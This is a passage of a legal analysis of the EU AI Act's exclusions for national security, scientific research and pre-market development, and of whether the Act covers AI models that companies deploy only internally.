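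Unlike national security, public security is part of law enforcement under Article 3(46), and the Act applies to it. National and public security are hard to separate. In *La Quadrature du Net* the Court distinguished a threat to national security from the general risk of disturbances or serious crime by the threat's nature, seriousness and specific circumstances. Vogiatzoglou objects that nobody can apply this test when a product goes on sale, since it depends on a threat that has not yet arisen. ECNL argued similarly that a developer will not distinguish between a tool for investigating drug gangs and one for investigating a bomb threat.

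The exclusion is hardest to apply to terrorism. The Court treats terrorism as a matter of national security, but Article 5 allows the police to use real-time facial recognition against a terrorist attack only under strict conditions. If every counter-terrorism operation were exempt, those conditions would almost never apply. The better reading is that police trying to prevent an attack are enforcing the law and need authorisation, even though an intelligence service pursuing the same people might not need it.

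Critics fear that governments will stretch the exclusion much further. Maggiore and colleagues warn that the police could use AI surveillance freely at climate demonstrations if they have national security concerns. Statewatch repeats the warning but adds that the practicalities may be more complicated. The law also counts against this use of the exclusion, because most demonstrations do not come close to destabilising the State, and keeping order at them is a matter of public security. But secrecy could let a government rely on a bad legal argument, because a supervisor cannot challenge the use of a system it does not know about. ECNL gives the example of Pegasus, spyware that its maker sold nominally for national security and that governments allegedly also used and abused in law enforcement.

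Campaigners also fear that governments will invoke national security to avoid the Act at borders. Some of the gaps there do not result from Article 2(3). Statewatch points out that the ban on real-time facial recognition covers only law enforcement, so it does not apply to border control.

Union agencies such as Europol and Frontex have a weaker claim to the exclusion, since the Guidelines place them within the Act. The Commission doesn't explain why, but it is probably because the Treaty reserves national security to the Member States, so a Union agency cannot claim it as its own task. This fits awkwardly with a test based on the purpose for which a system is used rather than the body using it, since Europol helps national forces fight terrorism.

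The limits of "military purposes" are also unclear. During the negotiations, ECNL asked whether the term covers an army using facial recognition on a peacekeeping mission, or civilian staff using it on a Union defence mission. Recital 24 settles the question for purely humanitarian work, but not for peacekeeping.

### Does the exclusion conflict with *La Quadrature du Net*?

French and Belgian law required telecoms companies to keep data on when, where and with whom all their customers communicated. British law, challenged in the parallel case *Privacy International*, allowed ministers to order companies to hand such data to the intelligence agencies in bulk. The governments argued that national security was outside Union law. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that Union law forbids such general and indiscriminate retention or transmission, even to safeguard national security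 (*Press Release No 123/20*, 2020). But it allowed indiscriminate retention for a limited period when a Member State faces a serious threat to its national security.

According to the Court, Union law applies when a State orders companies to process their customers' data. If an agency instead intercepts communications itself, without imposing duties on telecoms companies, national law governs the interception, subject to the European Convention on Human Rights.

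Vogiatzoglou argues that Article 2(3) conflicts with this case law because the article excludes private entities as well as public ones. On this view, the case law overrides the Act because it is part of the Union's primary law, which has the same rank as the Treaties. Vogiatzoglou adds that Member States first tried to insert almost the same clause into a proposed ePrivacy Regulation in 2021, in response to the ruling.

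This argument goes too far. The Court was interpreting the ePrivacy Directive, which already regulated how telecoms companies handle their customers' data. It held that a government cannot escape a Union law that applies to it simply by invoking national security. That does not mean every Union law must apply to national security. The legislators may give a law a narrower scope than the Treaties allow. The Commission's *Proposal 15.9.2022, Cyber Resilience Act* (2022), on the security of digital products, likewise leaves out products developed exclusively for national security or military purposes.

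Constantino and van der Linden conclude more modestly from the ruling that the Treaty did not *require* the legislators to exempt national security from the Act. That seems right. It weakens Recital 24, where the legislators present the exclusion as following from Article 4(2), but it does not make the exclusion unlawful.

The facts also differ, because an agency that buys facial recognition software does not impose a duty on the seller. Governments increasingly buy spyware and predictive tools from private firms, and *National Security and New Forms of Surveillance* describes the reach of Union law in this area as "unclear and convoluted".

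The case law is more useful for interpreting the exclusion than for challenging it. The Court reads security exceptions strictly and has its own definition of national security, so a government cannot bring ordinary policing under Article 2(3) by calling it national security. Other Union laws can still apply where the exclusion does. If a government orders a railway company to run facial recognition on its station cameras for the intelligence service, the AI Act may not apply, but on the reasoning in *La Quadrature du Net* the GDPR would still apply to the company.

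### Which other laws still apply

Data protection law is therefore the most important remaining limit under Union law. It also excludes national security, but only where the State acts alone. Vogiatzoglou thinks it applies whenever the data first came from a private company or the police. That may be too optimistic, because the 2020 rulings concerned what companies had to do with the data, not what an agency did with it afterwards. Data protection law also does not cover systems that use no personal data, and it will usually not help someone an agency films with its own cameras.

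Every Member State is a party to the European Convention on Human Rights, which has no general exception for national security. A State that watches people must have a legal basis and show that the interference is necessary in a democratic society. But courts normally rule only after the surveillance has taken place, and people rarely sue if they don't know that an agency has watched them. Rosamunde van Brakel, who teaches the legal and ethical issues of AI in Brussels, told Maggiore and colleagues that public-sector AI often affects vulnerable people who are in no position to complain.

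National law may be stricter than either. Anton Ekker, a Dutch digital rights lawyer, told the same journalists that he expects the exemptions to have little practical effect, because national and constitutional laws still protect fundamental rights. Ekker is right that an exclusion from one law is not permission, but these other laws mostly govern what the State may do to people and their data. Unlike the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, they do not generally require the maker of a facial recognition system to test it for errors, document its limits or report serious incidents. A person the system wrongly identifies may therefore have a remedy against the agency even if nobody had a duty to find the fault before the system was sold.

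The Council of Europe, the human rights organisation behind the Convention, has since made an AI treaty with a similar exclusion. Its committee of ministers adopted the treaty on 17 May 2024, according to the explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024). The treaty does not cover national defence, and States need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests. Constantino and van der Linden note that a draft of December 2023 exempted only "essential" interests, a word missing from the final text. Unlike Article 2(3), the treaty makes clear that exempt activities must still respect human rights law and democratic institutions. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) proposes that the Union join the treaty, but joining would not bring national security uses under the AI Act.

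No court appears to have ruled on Article 2(3) yet. National practice is hard to study because, as Tech Policy Press' *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability* observes, governments often classify these programmes. It cites France as an example, where a 2015 law gave the intelligence services broad powers to search large sets of communications metadata with algorithms. In *La Quadrature du Net*, the Court allowed States to require telecoms companies to carry out this kind of automated analysis only when they face a serious threat to national security that is genuine and present or foreseeable, and only if a court or independent body can review the decision. Those conditions still bind France, regardless of the AI Act's exclusions.

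## The exclusions for scientific research and pre-market development

The Act has two research exclusions. Article 2(6) depends on purpose, like the defence exclusion, and covers AI systems and models, including their output, only if scientific research and development is the "sole purpose" for which someone has developed them and put them into service. Article 2(8) covers research, testing and development on any AI system or model, even a commercial one, before it is placed on the market or put into service. It does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Digital Omnibus on AI left both paragraphs unchanged.

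A university that builds software to analyse tumour images can rely on Article 2(6) for as long as it uses the software only in its own studies. A company developing a diagnostic tool for sale can rely on Article 2(8) only until it releases the tool.

In Recital 25 the legislators explained that the Act should support innovation, respect freedom of science and not undermine research and development. They also explained that the Act still covers AI systems that researchers use but that were not developed solely for science. Meszaros, Huys and Ioannidis (2026), in *Challenges in applying the EU AI act research exemptions*, give the example of a university that buys a company's lung cancer tool and uses it only for research. The Act covers the tool because the company did not develop it solely for science. If research use alone were enough for an exclusion, companies could avoid the Act by selling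 first to customers who call themselves researchers.

### Three examples

To learn how people resist manipulative AI, psychologists might build a chatbot that uses deceptive cues to change what volunteers choose in a laboratory. The Act prohibits manipulative AI that is likely to cause significant harm, but Article 2(6) excludes a chatbot built only for this study. A company could run similar experiments under Article 2(8) while developing a product, but it could not release a product that breaks the ban. The European Commission's 2025 Guidelines use experiments with manipulative techniques as an example.

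Wernick and Meding (2025) argue in *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* that the research exclusions do not cover prohibited practices, so even in-house research could lead to liability. This stricter reading is hard to reconcile with the text, because both paragraphs disapply the whole Regulation, including its prohibitions.

**A city tests facial recognition on volunteers at a carnival.** In this example, also from the 2025 Guidelines, the volunteers have agreed to let the city use cameras to find them in the crowd. The city cannot rely on Article 2(8), because the carnival is a real-world setting. If the city wants to know whether the system is good enough to use, it cannot rely on Article 2(6) either, because that purpose is not purely scientific.

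The Act allows real-world tests of high-risk systems. The developer needs a testing plan, approval from the authorities and, as a rule, the informed consent of the participants. It can also test in a regulatory sandbox, a programme that an authority supervises. At the carnival, the cameras must scan every passer-by to find the volunteers, whose consent doesn't cover anyone else. The city would need a separate legal basis under the GDPR to scan the others. If the test is for policing, the ban on real-time facial recognition probably applies too, and it has no exception for volunteers.

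A university might put a research demo online that scores CVs and is open to anyone. Wernick and Meding point out that a model combined with a user interface counts as an AI system, so putting the demo online can amount to placing it on the market. Once strangers can use it for any purpose, the university will struggle to show that the demo's sole purpose is science. The Act's separate exclusion for open-source systems does not cover high-risk ones, and a CV scorer is likely to be high-risk.

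The university's best defence is that a product reaches the market only if it is supplied "in the course of a commercial activity". Under the Commission's general guide to product law, whether an activity is commercial depends on factors such as how regularly the organisation supplies the product and what it intends. Wernick and Meding think the term is broad enough to include professional academic work. Their reading seems too strict for a demo that accompanies one paper and goes offline after the conference, but more plausible for a tool that a laboratory maintains for years and that employers use. The definition of putting into service does not mention commercial activity, so supplying the tool directly to an employer could count as putting it into service.

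*Position*, a paper for one of the main machine learning conferences in 2026, argues that publishing may void the exclusions. The problem affects many researchers because these conferences encourage authors to publish code and models. Wernick and Meding advise researchers to publish only the model, not a working system, to state that it is for scientific research and not for high-risk uses, and to make users accept those limits. This should help, because a system's classification depends largely on the purpose its provider states, but they concede that it works less well for general-purpose models. A demo that identifies birdsong would raise little difficulty, since almost none of the Act's duties apply to it.

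### Who can claim to be doing science

The main practical argument for the exclusions is that the Act's duties suit manufacturers better than researchers. The Act requires providers to manage a high-risk system's risks throughout its life, which a doctoral student whose funding ends next year cannot do. Some useful experiments also require researchers to build systems that nobody should sell, such as a manipulative chatbot. Freedom of science is a right under Article 13 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. Critics complained that early drafts of the Act contained no research exclusion.

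The main criticism is that the Act defines neither "scientific research" nor "sole purpose". Liane Colonna, a law professor at Stockholm University, raised this while the Act was still a draft. According to Aalborg University's *The AI Act's Research Exemption* (2023), Colonna argued that the legislators had overlooked that public and private bodies now collaborate on research across disciplines. Either could therefore use the exclusion to avoid duties that should apply to them. The final Act still has no definition that would prevent this.

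The distinction is hard to draw in health research. Meszaros and colleagues note that some public funders require universities to work with companies, even on projects with no clear application at the start. They also describe a system that its developers first intended for detecting melanoma in patients but finished and used solely for research. On a strict reading, Article 2(6) does not cover this system, because the developers did not build it only for science from the beginning. Meszaros and colleagues consider the answer unclear and the strict result illogical. It would be more sensible to consider the purpose for which the developers finished the system, since no patient ever depended on it.

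A project can also move the other way, from science to commerce. Meszaros and colleagues ask whether it then loses the exclusion retroactively. Recital 25 suggests that it does not, because the duty to comply begins when a system that results from research goes on the market or into service. Developers may still have trouble complying, since they will need records of data and design choices that they had no duty to keep during the research.

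The boundary of Article 2(8) is also unclear, because the Act defines real-world testing but not "real-world conditions". In one example from Meszaros and colleagues, a device in a hospital room sends conversations between doctors and patients to a laboratory, where an unfinished diagnostic system makes predictions that no doctor sees. They think this may still be real-world testing, because the developer is trying out the system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory. If so, it would need approval and the patients' consent. If the device only checked whether the data transfer worked, the project might still be in the development phase.

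Constantino and van der Linden worry more about large organisations using research as a pretext. An agency might run a model that predicts who is committing fraud, "if only to see what the results would be". If its inspectors then use the results to choose whom to investigate, research is no longer the sole purpose, but the people they investigate would probably never learn that the model existed.

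These cases are hypothetical, and overly strict rules could also do harm. Bizzaro and Napolitano (2025), in *Balancing Innovation and Regulation*, compare the exclusions with the GDPR's special rules for research, which they say often created bureaucratic hurdles, especially for small institutions. They ask for detailed guidance and predictable safe harbours. The Commission has so far leaned towards strictness. Its 2025 Guidelines call for a narrow reading of the Act's exclusions, according to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*.

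A narrow reading of Article 2(6) would harm research less than critics fear, because Article 2(8) exempts most projects until release. Researchers are most exposed when they publish a working system or test one on patients, so guidance would be most useful for those two situations.

### AI that companies use only internally

The research exclusions are also central to a dispute about internal deployment, where a company uses its own AI without releasing it. Internal deployment can last for months or indefinitely. OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it to the public. Google DeepMind has used AlphaEvolve, a coding agent built on its Gemini models, to make training those models more efficient. The AI Act does not mention internal deployment by name, whereas California's Senate Bill 53 expressly requires large developers to manage catastrophic risks from internal use of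 their most advanced models.

Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memorandum from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, sets out four arguments that the Act nevertheless applies to internal AI systems:

1. Under Article 2(1)(a), a provider can put a system into service for its "own use in the Union". A company does this when it gives an internal coding agent to its staff in Dublin.
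2. Article 2(1)(a) also covers placing a system on the market, which means making it available there in the course of a commercial activity. Another Union regulation defines that phrase to include use in a company's own business.
3. Article 2(1)(b) covers deployers in the Union. A company that uses its own system there can be a deployer as well as its provider.
4. Under the output rule in Article 2(1)(c), a foreign company can come under the Act if its system runs abroad and its staff in the Union use the results.

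The first and third arguments are strong, because the definitions do not distinguish an AI company from a bank that builds software for its own staff. The second is the weakest. Pistillo accepts that it strains the ordinary meaning of "placing on the market" and leaves little difference between that and "putting into service".

A company could argue that its internal system is still in development and that Article 2(8) therefore excludes it. Pistillo answers that this exclusion ends when the company puts the system into service, whether inside or outside the company. That follows from the text, but it can be hard to tell when testing ends. Engineers may test a coding agent by giving it real work, and keep finding faults long after they have started to depend on it. A reasonable criterion is whether the company relies on the output for its ordinary business.

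The company could also argue that AI research is scientific research under Article 2(6). Pistillo replies that Recital 25 distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented" research, and uses REACH, the Union's chemicals regulation, to tell them apart. REACH limits scientific research to controlled conditions and less than one tonne of a substance a year, while product-oriented research can include full-scale production. Applied to AI, this distinction would exclude from the Act small experiments that are not aimed at a product, such as training a model to misbehave in order to study the fault. The Act would still cover work on a more efficient training process.

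Pistillo admits that scale is a doubtful test, since CERN's particle collider is both enormous and scientific. The GDPR also complicates this argument, because its recitals count technological development and privately funded research as scientific. If the AI Act used the same meaning, much of an AI company's research might qualify for the exclusion. Purpose is the better test because it follows the distinction in Recital 25, though a basic discovery about how models learn may end up in a company's next product.

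Even if "scientific" is read broadly, the exclusion still requires a model to be "specifically developed" for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. A company that uses one model for research, coding and legal work cannot meet this requirement.

### Why general-purpose models are harder to bring in

The four arguments are stronger for AI systems than for general-purpose models, whose providers fall under Article 2(1) only if they place the model on the market. Article 3(63) also excludes from the definition of a general-purpose model any model "used for research, development or prototyping activities" before it is placed on the market.

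The duties most relevant to automated AI research apply to models rather than AI systems. The provider of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk", a category for the most capable models, must evaluate the model, reduce its dangers, secure it and report serious incidents. A system that writes and tests machine learning code is not in a high-risk category, so treating it as a system under the Act adds little beyond the AI literacy duty.

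Pistillo's main reply relies on Recital 97, which treats a model as placed on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. A model needs access to code, data and computing power to do research, so companies will normally build it into a system first. Pistillo adds that, under the opposite reading, the Act would perversely cover internal systems built on narrow models but not those built on the most powerful ones.

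But Recital 97 contains an exception, which Pistillo quotes only in a footnote. The duties for models should not apply when a provider uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A company could argue that automated research fits this description, but an authority could answer that the research is essential if it produces the company's next commercial model.

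The recital also states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties, which favours coverage. It then repeats that the definition excludes models used before release solely for research, development and prototyping. These passages do not settle the question, and a recital cannot override Article 3(63).

The words "used for research" in Article 3(63) are also ambiguous, since they could refer to a model that researchers are studying or to one that does research for them. The first meaning fits better with "prototyping" and with the statement in Recital 25 that AI tools for research generally stay under the Act. On that reading, a company could experiment on its unreleased model without complying with the Act, but would have to comply if it used the model to do research.

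The Commission has given some support to the view that the Act covers models used internally. Pistillo notes that the Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models include a model "used for internal processes" among their examples of placing on the market. Given Recital 97, this presumably means processes that are essential to a product or service, or that affect people's rights.

The voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models treats the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. Signatories must report how they have used a covered model and how they expect to use it, including to develop other models. They must also describe how they plan to develop it further over the next six months, including with the help of other AI. The Commission's AI Office could therefore learn something about an internal model from the report on a released one, even if the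 Act does not cover the internal model.

### An unreleased model in California

A company in California could use an unreleased general-purpose model to run experiments, write training code and report what works. It could then send the results to its engineers in Dublin, who would use them to build the company's next product.

If the engineers receive only the results, the output rule probably applies to the AI system, because the company intends them to use the system's output in the Union. The company is then a deployer with a literacy duty towards the staff who run the system. It is probably not a provider, because using one's own system counts as putting it into service only when the use takes place in the Union, and the company runs the system in California. For the same reason, the passage in Recital 97 about building a model into a system does not apply, so the company has no duties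 for the model.

If the engineers in Dublin can log in and give the system tasks, the company has a much weaker case. It has made the system available for its own use in the Union, which makes it the system's provider. On Pistillo's reading, it has also placed the model on the market. If the model is capable enough to have systemic risk, the company must meet the duties for such models. The company would probably contest this by relying on Article 3(63) and the exception for purely internal processes. It could not easily rely on Article 2(6), because its engineers are building a product.

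The answer would be less clear if the company had built the system solely to study how neural networks work. Article 2(6) refers to "AI systems or AI models", and Pistillo leaves open how the exclusion applies when a purely scientific system contains a general-purpose model that was not built only for science.

The company could therefore avoid most of the possible duties by keeping its Dublin staff off the system and emailing them the results. The output rule does not prevent this, because it does not cover general-purpose models. If the company later offers the model in the Union and the model has systemic risk, the company will have to assess that risk across the model's whole life, including its development. That duty may never arise if the company never releases the model.
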